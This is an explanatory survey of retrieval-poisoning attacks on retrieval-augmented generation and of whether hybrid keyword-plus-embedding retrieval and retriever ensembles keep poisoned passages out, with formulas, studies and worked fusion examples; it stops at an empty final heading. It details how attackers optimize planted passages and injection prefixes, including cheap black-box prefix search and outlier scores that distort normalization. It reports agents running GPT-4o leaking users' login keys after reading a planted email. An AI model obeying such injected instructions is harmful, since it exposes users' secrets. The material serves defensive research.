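# Hybrid and ensemble retrieval as a defense against poisoned passages

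## What are retrieval poisoning, hybrid retrieval and retriever ensembles?

Retrieval poisoning means planting text in a document collection so that a search system returns it for queries an attacker targets. It matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it, so whoever wrote those documents can influence the answer. Many RAG systems use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the system ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Hybrid retrieval combines a dense ranking with a keyword ranking, usually computed with a formula called BM25. A retriever ensemble combines the rankings or scores of two or more embedding models. Engineers adopted hybrid retrieval because it improves search results. Thornton (2026) argues in *Semantic Chameleon*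 that it also defends against poisoning.

### From the index to the prompt

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. The system needs an index before anyone asks this question, and *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls building it the ingestion phase. The system cuts each document into chunks of limited size and stores word-frequency statistics for BM25, an embedding vector, or both for each chunk. These chunks are the passages that the system will later rank.

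When the question arrives, the retriever scores it against the passages in the index and keeps the k best. Zou and colleagues set k to 5, and Thornton gives 3 to 5 as common in production. The system then puts the question and those passages in a prompt, and the language model generates its answer from that prompt. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that production systems often add a reranker between retrieval and generation. A reranker is a slower model that takes the question and one candidate passage as a single input and gives the pair a new score. These scores determine which few candidates go into the prompt.

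Attackers poison retrieval by planting text in the collection that the retriever searches. Zou and colleagues list edits to Wikipedia pages, fake news posts and malicious websites, plus insiders who can add files to a company's private database. They cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, add Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records. As *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) summarizes, the usual assumptions are that the attacker can write to part of the source, cannot control what users ask, and has limited or no access to the retriever and the language model. The attacker does not retrain or alter a model, which distinguishes this attack from training-data poisoning.

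Poisoning can succeed with very little text. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the language model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attackers who can plant only one document per target.

### Two ways to score a passage

A dense retriever typically has two encoders, one for queries and one for passages, though some models use the same network for both. Write E_q(q) for the query's vector and E_p(p) for the passage's. The similarity score is then the dot product

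$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(p)$$

or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The choice has consequences for security. A dot product grows with the length of the passage's vector as well as with its direction, so a passage can score highly by having a very long vector. Cosine similarity removes length and leaves only direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine popular embedding models and found those that use the dot product more vulnerable than those that use cosine.

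BM25 works on word counts alone. For a query Q with words q₁ to q_m and a passage d, *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives the common form, in which the rarity term IDF simplifies to the second line:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\,\frac{f(q_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(q_i)=\log\frac{N+1}{n(q_i)+0.5}$$

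Here f(q_i, d) is the number of times the word q_i occurs in the passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n(q_i) is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b are typically set to 1.5 and 0.75. *Class BM25Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used search library Apache Lucene, describes k₁ as controlling saturation and b as controlling how much passage length affects the score.

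Saturation means that each further occurrence of a word adds less to a passage's score. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor never reaches 2.5. The weight itself comes from the IDF term, which is higher for rarer words. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, while a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Length normalization discounts long passages because they contain more words of every kind. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence multiplies the weight by 0.69 instead of 1.

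For defense, the formula's most important property is that a passage containing none of the query's words scores zero, however close its embedding is to the query's.

### How an attack builds a passage for one embedding model

Early attacks on text retrieval made small edits to a passage to change its rank for one or a few queries. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) pursued the harder goal of planting new passages that would be retrieved for a broad set of queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. Most gradient-based attacks on dense retrieval derive from their method.

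It starts from an ordinary passage and changes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The gradient of the similarity score gives a cheap estimate of which replacement token would raise the score most. The program checks the best candidates against the real model, makes the most helpful swap, and goes on for thousands of steps. The target can be a single query or a whole group of them. For a group Q, the quantity to raise is the average similarity of the passage a to all the queries, and because the dot product is linear this equals the similarity to their mean vector:

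$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a)=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)\Big)^{\top}E_p(a)$$

So an attacker can target many queries by targeting one point, the center of the group. When the queries are too varied for one center, the attacker sorts them into clusters and builds a passage for each. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) used the center to cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

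Zhong and colleagues' results varied widely by model. Against Contriever, an embedding model pretrained without labeled question-passage pairs, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of unseen test questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. Against DPR, which was trained on labeled pairs from that same set, a single passage never reached the top 20, and with fifty passages the attack succeeded for 18.8% of questions. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, every dense model tested returned at least one planted passage for at least half of the questions. Li and colleagues largely reproduced these figures and found the attack weaker against more recent models. Newer attack methods have appeared since 2023, and later sections give the current results.

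The passages are gibberish. One that Zhong and colleagues built for a cluster of basketball questions is a string of unrelated words, including "bulls" and "russell", which relate to basketball. Using GPT-2, an off-the-shelf language model, to measure how improbable the text was separated such passages from real ones almost perfectly.

### What the attacker knows

A query-specific attack targets one known query, and a universal attack targets many, including unseen ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe an intermediate case in which the attacker knows the topic of the queries but not their wording, as someone spreading falsehoods about a public figure would. They consider this the most realistic setting because it resembles ordinary search-engine manipulation. Planted passages amounting to 0.0001% of the collection or less were enough to appear in the top results for most queries on the chosen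 topic. Attacks on all topics at once needed far more passages.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the embedding model's weights and can compute gradients. This assumption often holds. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open-source models among the ten best-performing retrievers of the time, and Zou and colleagues note that NVIDIA's ChatRTX used a publicly downloadable one by default. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but black-box settings differ in what else the attacker can access, so a result in one may not hold in another. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot send queries to the retriever, whereas Nie and colleagues' can read the reranker's scores.

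The choice of attack depends on whether the attacker knows that the system is hybrid. An attacker who assumes pure dense retrieval will run an embedding-only attack, which ignores keyword matching. One who knows the system is hybrid can run a joint attack, which optimizes for keywords and for one or more embedding models together. Thornton tests both. It would be a mistake to count on the attacker's ignorance, though, because an attacker who doesn't know which retriever is in use has good reason to prepare for all of them. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with no knowledge of the target system and no way to query it. They train a language model to write poisoned passages, and reward it for a BM25-style keyword score and for average similarity across several embedding models.

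### Exposure and attack success

Exposure is the share of target queries for which at least one poisoned passage enters the top k. Zhong and colleagues call this "attack success rate", and Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k. The figure depends on k, since a passage ranked 15th counts when k is 20 but not when k is 5. It also depends on how many poisoned passages must reach the top k. Thornton's attack plants two documents that work as a pair. In 50 attacks on pure dense retrieval, both documents reached the top 5 in 38% of cases and at least one did in 72%, which is the exposure as defined here.

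Attack success, in the stricter sense, is the share of target queries for which the system gives the attacker's intended answer. Zou and colleagues measured both attack success and retrieval for several kinds of planted text, with Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. They planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so their retrieval score is the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned.

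| Planted text (Natural Questions) | Retrieved passages that were poisoned | Questions given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with nothing added | 100% | 3% |
| Token-swapped passages by Zhong and colleagues' method | 99% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A written false claim, with no effort to rank highly | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box version | 96% | 97% |

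The token-swapped passages took nearly every slot in the prompt but changed almost no answers, because gibberish contains no claim for the language model to repeat. The plain false claim filled only half the slots and still changed 69% of answers. Zou and colleagues therefore treat retrieval and influence on the answer as separate conditions, both of which an attack must meet.

A readable false claim can also fail after retrieval. Nie and colleagues found that many existing attacks lose much of their force at the reranker, which favors coherent passages that answer the question. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), 43.5% of the attack's failures came from reworded queries that changed what the retriever returned, 31.0% from the language model hedging, and 24.5% from other passages in the prompt outweighing the poisoned one. More than half of the failures therefore happened after the search stage.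 It is also a mistake to skip the search stage when testing. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) took attacks that earlier work had tested on a fixed list of documents and reran them with a real search over the altered collection. About a fifth of them never got through the search.

Hybrid retrieval and retriever ensembles act only on the search stage, so they should be judged by exposure, the extent to which poisoned passages reach the prompt. Low exposure limits the harm because a passage outside the prompt cannot affect the answer, but high exposure does not establish how much harm occurs.

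### The hypothesis

An optimizer that targets one embedding model's score will exploit any feature that raises it, even one unrelated to relevance. Vector length is the best-documented example. When Li and colleagues attacked Contriever, the planted passages had vectors of length 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. Zhong and colleagues had already seen the same pattern. When they capped vector length at 1.75, the share of queries exposed to planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, but ordinary retrieval accuracy also fell, from 56.7% to 53.4%.

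The hypothesis is that a passage tuned to one model's quirks should get only an ordinary or low score from a second scorer, so a system that requires high scores from both should leave it out. The second scorer can be BM25, which uses no vectors, or another embedding model with different quirks. How close real systems come to requiring both scores depends on the fusion rule, the formula that merges the rankings.

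This defense depends on two conditions. First, transfer must be low, so that a passage optimized on one model does badly on others. Zhong and colleagues' passages succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on closely related models and never on BM25, but they came from one early method. Second, the attacker must be unable to satisfy both scorers at once, which seems less likely to hold. BM25 is a public formula, and anyone who knows the query can include its words. A universal attacker has more trouble, because no short passage can contain the words of every query. When Zhong and colleagues aimed their method at BM25 directly, it produced passages of one repeated token, such as "what" fifty times, and none reached the top results. BM25's saturation for repeated words and low weight for common ones would explain this.

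Requiring two scorers to agree can exclude a passage that resembles the query only in one model's vector space, but there is no obvious way to use it to exclude a false statement written like a relevant one. Such a statement can satisfy both scorers for the same reason that honest, relevant passages do.

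## Does a passage optimized for one embedding model fool another?

A passage that an attacker optimizes on one embedding model (the source) rarely ranks highly on another (the target) if it is nonsense text aimed at many queries. In two large tests, such passages almost never reached the top results of any model other than their source. Passages aimed at a single known query transfer better. In one experiment, short prefixes built on OpenAI's embedding model reached the top 5 for most queries on nearly every other model. A second embedding model can keep out only the passages that fail to transfer to it, so a defender needs to know which of these results applies.

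### Universal passages barely transfer

Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a token-swapping method, to retrieval. In their 2025 reproduction of that work, Li and colleagues tested transfer among seven embedding models: Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages with real search queries), two versions of DPR, ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+. For each source model, they built 10 or 50 passages from the training questions of Natural Questions. They planted these among 2.7 million real passages and searched the collection with every other model, using 3,452 unseen questions.

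In most transfers from one embedding model to another, the poisoned passages reached the top 20 for 0.0% of questions, and the exceptions were small. The result was the same with Zhong and colleagues' code, with the team's own faster version, and on MS MARCO. The passages did work on the models they were optimized for. With 50 passages, the faster version reached the top 20 for 99.4% of questions on Contriever, 43.4% on ANCE and 12.0% in the weaker of the two DPR results.

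Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Six of their eight models are large language models adapted to produce embeddings. The other two, Contriever and BGE-M3, use the older, smaller encoder design. They used Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one article. These were the white-box results with 50 planted passages and a cutoff of 20:

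| Model attacked with its own passages | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The team then tried every pairing of source and target model on all three datasets. Passages optimized for one model succeeded against another for less than 1% of queries in every case. This included attacks on Contriever, although passages optimized for Contriever itself succeeded for 89% to 99% of queries.

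These near-zero figures are most informative where the attack worked against the model it was optimized for, such as Contriever on all three datasets and BGE-M3 and Linq on HotpotQA. Passages optimized for those models still failed against other models. GTE resisted even the passages optimized for it, so there was no reason to expect them to fool other models. On MS MARCO, four of the eight models were below 1% against their own passages.

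Contriever is also an unusual source. Li and colleagues link its weakness to dot-product scoring, which can favor long vectors. That advantage cannot carry over to a target that uses cosine, which ignores vector length. This probably explains part of why passages optimized for Contriever fail to transfer, though the study did not test it separately.

A transfer rate of 0% also means only that no planted passage reached the top 20. A passage ranked 21st counts the same as one ranked last, but in a system that merges two rankings, the passage ranked 21st can have a much better chance of being retrieved.

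### Short prefixes built for one query

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, got much higher transfer with a different kind of attack. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the language model follows them after retrieval. Such instructions have little in common with users' questions. Planted alone, they never reached the top 5 in any of the 11 collections in the study. The attack therefore puts a short prefix, ten tokens by default, in front of the instructions. Writing D for the instructions, q for one known query and x for the prefix, the attacker looks for the x that maximizes

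$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,D)\big)$$

where the double bar means that one text follows the other. The search needs no gradients. It submits candidate texts to the embedding model and uses the vectors that come back to improve the candidates, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The attacker cannot read the collection and plants one text per query.

For each collection, the team sampled 100 queries and measured exposure at a cutoff of 5. With GTE-ModernBERT, a small open model, prefixes of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect exposure on seven collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a debate collection whose queries are whole arguments, were harder to attack, and exposure there typically passed 80% with around 15 tokens. The usual black-box method, which repeats the query in front of the instructions, reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

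The team also attacked eight models on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents. The eight were GTE-ModernBERT, Contriever, three sizes of Qwen3, and commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The attack achieved close to perfect exposure across model sizes and types, although exposure was 80% for OpenAI's model in another test in the same work. Each prefix took at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's or Voyage's model and up to $0.76 with Alibaba's.

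All of those prefixes faced the model they were meant for. The transfer test, also on FiQA, gave mixed results:

- Prefixes built on one Qwen model, including Alibaba's commercial one, transferred well to the others in the family.
- Prefixes built on the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top 5 for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model.
- Prefixes built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the eight targets and exceeded 60% on every target except Contriever. The eight include OpenAI's model itself.

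Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Chang and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry, but another of their experiments suggests a reason. When they moved a finished prefix from the start of the text to the 20th position, exposure on OpenAI's model fell from 80% to almost zero, but most other models still returned the text for more than half of the queries. Scattering the prefix's tokens at random through the text cut exposure to 6% on OpenAI's model, while five of the others stayed above 80%. Most of the models apparently respond mainly to which words are present, whereas OpenAI's also responds to their position. A prefix optimized for OpenAI's model may therefore also work on the others, but one optimized for the others would not necessarily work on OpenAI's. This is an inference from the two experiments, and the study does not test it directly.

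The prefixes also held up when the wording of the query changed. Paraphrasing users' queries lowered exposure by less than 10% on most collections, and optimizing against several paraphrases at once removed that loss. In a test on the Enron email archive, AI agents rewrote users' questions before searching, sometimes heavily, but the planted email still reached the top 5 in nearly every trial. What the agents then did varied widely with the task and the system. In the most serious case, a version of the attack that combined the prefix with the question itself led a group of cooperating agents running GPT-4o to send out the user's private login keys in 80% of trials. A single agent running the same model did so in only 2% to 4%.

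Chang and colleagues say that they did not test hybrid retrieval or rerankers, and that a successful attacker probably needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the system uses.

### Related models and narrower targets

Ben-Tov and Sharif varied how much the attacker knows about the queries, so their transfer test helps connect the results for universal passages with those for single-query prefixes. Their attack, GASLITE, appends optimized text to a statement the attacker wants to promote. On MS MARCO, one passage aimed at one known query always reached the top 10 of the model it was optimized for, for all nine models. With ten passages aimed at a topic, average exposure ranged from 26.5% to 100%, depending on the model. With 100 passages aimed at all queries, it ranged from 0.5% to 93.6%.

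They then tested each model on the passages optimized for the others. Transfer was usually limited and occurred mainly between related models: Contriever and its fine-tuned version, two models that share the MPNet base, and E5 and Arctic, which was trained on top of E5. Passages aimed at a topic transferred better than those aimed at all queries.

Two of the nine models account for part of that last difference. They returned universal passages for fewer than 1% of queries even when the attacker had optimized on them, so those passages had almost no success to transfer. The tests also used passages that GASLITE had optimized for only one model. An attacker who wanted transfer would optimize for it, and Hu and colleagues found that training on three embedding models raised success on other retrievers.

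### Imitating a document that already ranks well

The attacks described so far start from queries. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, use no query and start from a document that already ranks first. Their method looks for a new text whose embedding stays close to that document's embedding while its words differ as much as possible. It adjusts the vectors, which can be changed in small continuous steps, and then converts the result back into words. The text is still meaningless, but a language model assigns it a much higher probability than HotFlip's output.

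The source model was SimLM, and the four target models had different designs. DPR compares single vectors, ColBERTv2 compares texts token by token, and a SimLM reranker and RankLLaMA each score the query and document together. On most of the six datasets, the new passages transferred better than HotFlip's. DPR was nearly always harder to fool than ColBERTv2 or the SimLM reranker, and RankLLaMA also resisted relatively well.

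These results use a much looser measure of success than the near-zero ones, so the two conflict less than they seem to. An attack counts as successful if the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document. In TREC DL 2019, one of the datasets, a query has about 95 relevant documents on average, and the last of them may rank very low. In the white-box results on that dataset, documents made by adding random noise met this measure for 73.5% of queries but reached the top 10 for only 2.3%. The transfer figures use the same measure, so they show that the passages gained rank on other models, but not that they would have entered a RAG prompt.

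Two attacks that produce readable documents give firmer evidence of transfer. *SilentRetrieval* optimizes one document per query on Contriever. Its documents reached the top 10 for an average of 64.7% of queries across unseen retrievers, including ColBERT and commercial embedding models. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write false but fluent documents, using SimLM's scores as part of the reward. These documents transferred to rankers of several designs, including a commercial model from Cohere. They ranked first much more often than token-swapped text and nearly always outranked at least one relevant document.

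### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Target of each passage | Planted text | Success means | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Many queries | Nonsense | Top 20 | Mostly 0% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Many queries | Nonsense | Top 20 | Always under 1% |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | One query, a topic, or all queries | A statement plus optimized words | Top 10 | Mainly between related models |
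| Chang and colleagues | One query | Short prefix plus instructions | Top 5 | 10% from the smallest Qwen3 to OpenAI; 74% average from OpenAI |
| Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025 | One existing document | Less improbable nonsense | Outranks one relevant document | Above HotFlip on most datasets |
| *SilentRetrieval* | One query | Fluent document | Top 10 | 64.7% average |

The cutoff cannot explain the pattern, because Chang and colleagues used the strictest cutoff and still found far more transfer than either study that counted the top 20.

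Of the factors that might affect transfer, the breadth of the target has the best experimental support. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the attack and the models fixed, varied what the attacker knew about the queries, and found that transfer weakened as the target broadened. The comparison is imperfect because the number of planted passages also changed and broad attacks were weaker from the start. A plausible explanation is that two competent models place similar text near a specific question because both learned to put its answers there. There is less reason to expect them to place similar text near the center of thousands of unrelated questions, since no ordinary text describes that location. None of these studies measured how similar the models' placements are.

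Shared ancestry also helps passages transfer between models, but it isn't sufficient. Ben-Tov and Sharif observed that transfer concentrates within model families, as did Chang and colleagues. Yet the 2025 reproduction found little or no transfer, even though it included two versions of Contriever and two of DPR. In the 2026 study, transfer between Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed, which is built on Qwen3, also stayed below 1%. Shared ancestry seems to help passages that already have a narrow target, but to do little for nonsense passages meant to match any query.

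A third explanation is that some attacks leave words in the text that any retriever would treat as relevant. GASLITE's passage for a question about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse contains "cassidy", "horse" and "name" among the garbled text. In Chang and colleagues' attack on financial documents, the most common token in the prefixes was "business". *SilentRetrieval* starts from the passage that already ranks first for the query, so its documents are relevant on every model before any optimization.

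A baseline in the experiment by Li, Lupart and colleagues comes closest to testing this idea. They took a top-ranked document and replaced 30% of its tokens at random. These unoptimized documents transferred better than the output of either optimized attack. The comparison held the source model, queries and datasets fixed, so it is good evidence that surviving relevant text carries over between models, although it relies on the loose measure of success. Li, Lupart and colleagues speculate that their method's advantage over HotFlip comes from more natural text.

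If poisoned passages fool multiple embedding models because they contain relevant words, then the passages most likely to fool a second embedding model are also the most likely to score well on BM25. Hybrid retrieval with BM25 would therefore tend to fail on the same passages as an ensemble with a second embedding model.

Collection size is a weaker explanation for the difference in transfer results than it first appears. Chang and colleagues tested transfer on only 58,000 documents, while both studies that found near-zero transfer used millions. But in their direct attacks, Chang and colleagues found no relation between collection size and success. Success depended on competition, which they measured as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document. On MS MARCO this averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. *SilentRetrieval*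 did become less effective with size, with exposure falling from 84.6% among 361,000 passages to 74.2% in a sampled test built from 21 million. Neither result concerns transfer. A prefix optimized for a different model has a smaller similarity margin, so strong competition could well hurt it more, and the 74% average from FiQA may not hold on a collection with many good answers to each query.

Li and colleagues suggested in 2025 that HotFlip's passages fail to fool other models because they depend heavily on the source model's gradients and on how that model represents individual tokens. They did not test the idea, and later results fit it only partly. Chang and colleagues' search uses no gradients, but its prefixes still transferred poorly from the smallest Qwen3 model to OpenAI's. GASLITE uses gradients, yet its passages transferred between models in the same family.

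Tokenization may also have lowered HotFlip's figures. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the earlier method often produces token sequences that change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. Requiring their own attack to avoid such sequences raised its success by about 10%. A passage must go through this conversion to reach a model that splits text into different tokens, so some of the failure to transfer may come from damage to the passage during conversion.

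### Attackers who do not rely on luck

Direct transfer is a weak test of black-box risk because it assumes an attacker who optimizes a passage on one model and plants it without learning anything about the model the system uses. The more common black-box attack first trains a surrogate, a copy that imitates the target model, and optimizes passages on the copy. Li and colleagues (2026) tested direct transfer instead because training good surrogates for several large models would have been expensive, and a poor surrogate would have made a vulnerable model look safe. They warn that attacks through a faithful surrogate could come much closer to white-box results than direct transfer does.

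Training surrogates of commercial embedding models is feasible. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes training copies based on BERT, a small open language model, using only the vectors that commercial embedding services return. The copies worked well as retrievers, but they may not be good surrogates for an attack, because a copy can agree with the original on ordinary text and still differ on the strange inputs that an optimizer finds. This should affect attacks that rely on relevant words less than attacks that rely on a model's quirks.

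An attacker can also query the real model instead of a copy. Chang and colleagues did this for single queries, and *TROPT* (2026) reports a similar result for a whole topic. Its ten passages were optimized only through the public interface of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For most queries about Harry Potter, they appeared in the top results from a collection of 8 million passages. The attacker did not need to know the exact wording of the queries.

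White-box results from HotFlip can also understate the risk. In the 2026 study, universal HotFlip passages succeeded for at most 11% of queries on Qwen3. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a small Qwen3 embedding model with GASLITE and, using ten passages, reached the top 10 for 43% of queries on a chosen topic. When they knew the query in advance, one passage always reached the top 10.

Low transfer therefore helps a defender most when the attacker doesn't know the second model and can't query it. If the second model is a commercial service that the attacker can identify, a prefix for it costs about 21 cents per query. The attacker can't query a privately fine-tuned model this way because it has no public interface. But many such models start from a public one, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found transfer between Contriever and its fine-tuned version, which suggests that an attacker could optimize on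 the public model and still have some success.

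## How does the fusion rule decide whether a poisoned passage gets through?

A poisoned passage that ranks first on one embedding model and badly everywhere else may still reach the prompt, depending on the fusion rule. The two common rules, a weighted sum of scores and reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), both add up points from each ranking, so first place in one can make up for a poor place in another. The poisoned passage stays out of the top k only if at least k genuine passages get a higher total. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

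### Weighted sums

BM25 scores and embedding similarities have different scales. OpenSearch's *Reciprocal rank fusion*, a documentation page for an open-source search engine, gives the example of a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87. If a system added such scores directly, the keyword score would decide almost everything. Most systems therefore normalize first, usually with min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score among the candidates to 0 and the highest to 1:

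$$\hat{s}=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

The fused score is then a weighted average of the normalized dense score v̂ and the normalized BM25 score b̂:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

The weight α runs from 0 (keywords only) to 1 (embeddings only). Thornton tested this kind of hybrid with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next section gives the results.

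Suppose a poisoned passage has the highest dense score and contains none of the query's words. Its normalized dense score is 1 and its normalized lexical score is 0, so its fused score is α. The table compares this passage with three genuine ones.

| Passage | Dense | BM25 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Genuine, good on both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
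| Genuine, mostly dense | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Genuine, mostly keywords | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

At α = 0.5, all three genuine passages beat the poisoned one. At 0.7 only the first does, and it loses too once α exceeds about 0.78. In general, a genuine passage beats this poisoned passage when

$$\frac{\hat{b}}{1-\hat{v}}>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0.5 this means that its two scores must add up to more than 1.

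The result also depends on what the system does with a passage that only one retriever returned. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, computed the missing score before fusing. A simpler system might count it as zero. For example, a genuine passage with a BM25 score of 0.9 and a dense score of 0.6 might fall just outside the dense results. At α = 0.5, its fused score is 0.75 if the system computes the dense score, but 0.45 if the system fills in a zero, below the poisoned passage's 0.50.

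### How one extreme score distorts the others

Min-max scaling gives the top dense passage a score of 1 whether it leads by a little or a lot. A large lead helps the attacker by lowering everyone else's score. Suppose the genuine passages have raw dense scores from 1.0 to 1.7 and the poisoned passage scores 8.0. Without the poisoned passage, the best genuine passage would get a normalized score of 1. With it, that passage gets

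$$\frac{1.7-1.0}{8.0-1.0}=0.1$$

Even with a perfect BM25 score, this passage now ranks below the poisoned one when α exceeds about 0.53. The dense scores of the genuine passages are also now so close together that their order depends almost entirely on BM25.

Gaps of this size are plausible with dot-product scoring. The poisoned passages that Li and colleagues built for Contriever had vectors about five times as long as normal. Cosine similarity limits the damage because it cannot exceed 1. If genuine cosines run from 0.5 to 0.8, a poisoned passage with a cosine of 1.0 still leaves the best genuine passage with a normalized score of 0.6.

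Bruch and colleagues also used a variant that replaces the lowest retrieved score with the lowest possible one, which is −1 for cosine. In the same example, the best genuine passage then gets 0.9, so BM25 has more influence at the same α. The variant needs a score with a lower limit, and a dot product may have none. They used ordinary min-max scaling for TAS-B, an embedding model whose scores have no such limit.

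A weight α that keeps poisoned passages out of one system's results may fail in another system that normalizes scores differently. Bruch and colleagues proved that, for any single query, a weighted sum of min-max scaled scores can produce the same ranking as a weighted sum of scores normalized by mean and standard deviation, but the two sums need different values of α.

Switching to means and standard deviations does not remove the problem. The Qdrant vector database's documentation, *Hybrid and Multi-Stage Queries*, describes a rule that puts scores on a scale from three standard deviations below the mean to three above, and warns that a single outlier can skew it. With 19 genuine scores spread evenly from 1.0 to 1.7 and a poisoned passage at 8.0, the rule gives the poisoned passage about 1.20 and the best genuine passage about 0.50.

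Rank-based rules avoid this distortion, because a passage that leads by 6.3 points and one that leads by 0.01 both rank first. Bruch and colleagues see this as a weakness for ordinary search, since the size of a lead is often useful information. It helps a defender, though, because an attacker gains nothing by widening a poisoned passage's lead.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced RRF as a simple baseline and found that it did better than most of the established methods they compared it with. A passage's score is the sum, over all the lists that contain it, of

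$$\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}}$$

The constant 60 in reciprocal rank fusion comes from a pilot study that merged 30 configurations of one search engine and found that the exact value mattered little for search quality. The constant is partly meant to limit the effect of a single unusual system that ranks a document highly. Such a system supplied one of the 30 rankings in the pilot, but it supplies one of only two in a hybrid of BM25 and one embedding model.

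A poisoned passage that ranks first in the dense list and is absent from the BM25 list scores 1/61, or about 0.0164. A genuine passage ranked 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or about 0.0165, and narrowly beats it. If the genuine passage ranks 62nd in both, the two tie. A genuine passage ranked 10th in one list beats the poisoned passage if it ranks 414th or better in the other.

RRF is therefore hard on a passage that appears in only one list. It is much easier on a passage that also gets a mediocre place in the second list:

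| Poisoned passage's BM25 rank (first in the dense list) | A genuine passage beats it if ranked this high or higher in both lists |
|---|---|
| Absent | 61st |
| 100th | 28th |
| 50th | 18th |
| 10th | 5th |
| 1st | None can |

If a poisoned passage ranks 100th in the BM25 list instead of being absent from it, the range of ranks at which a genuine passage can beat it shrinks by more than half. An attacker may need to include only a few of the query's words to reach 100th place.

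The fusion rule does not block a poisoned passage that ranks high in both lists. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used RRF to merge rankings from BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors. For each query, they planted one document containing the query's full text. The planted document reached the top 10 for every query on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and for 88.9% of queries on the medical collection NFCorpus.

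### How many genuine passages appear in both lists

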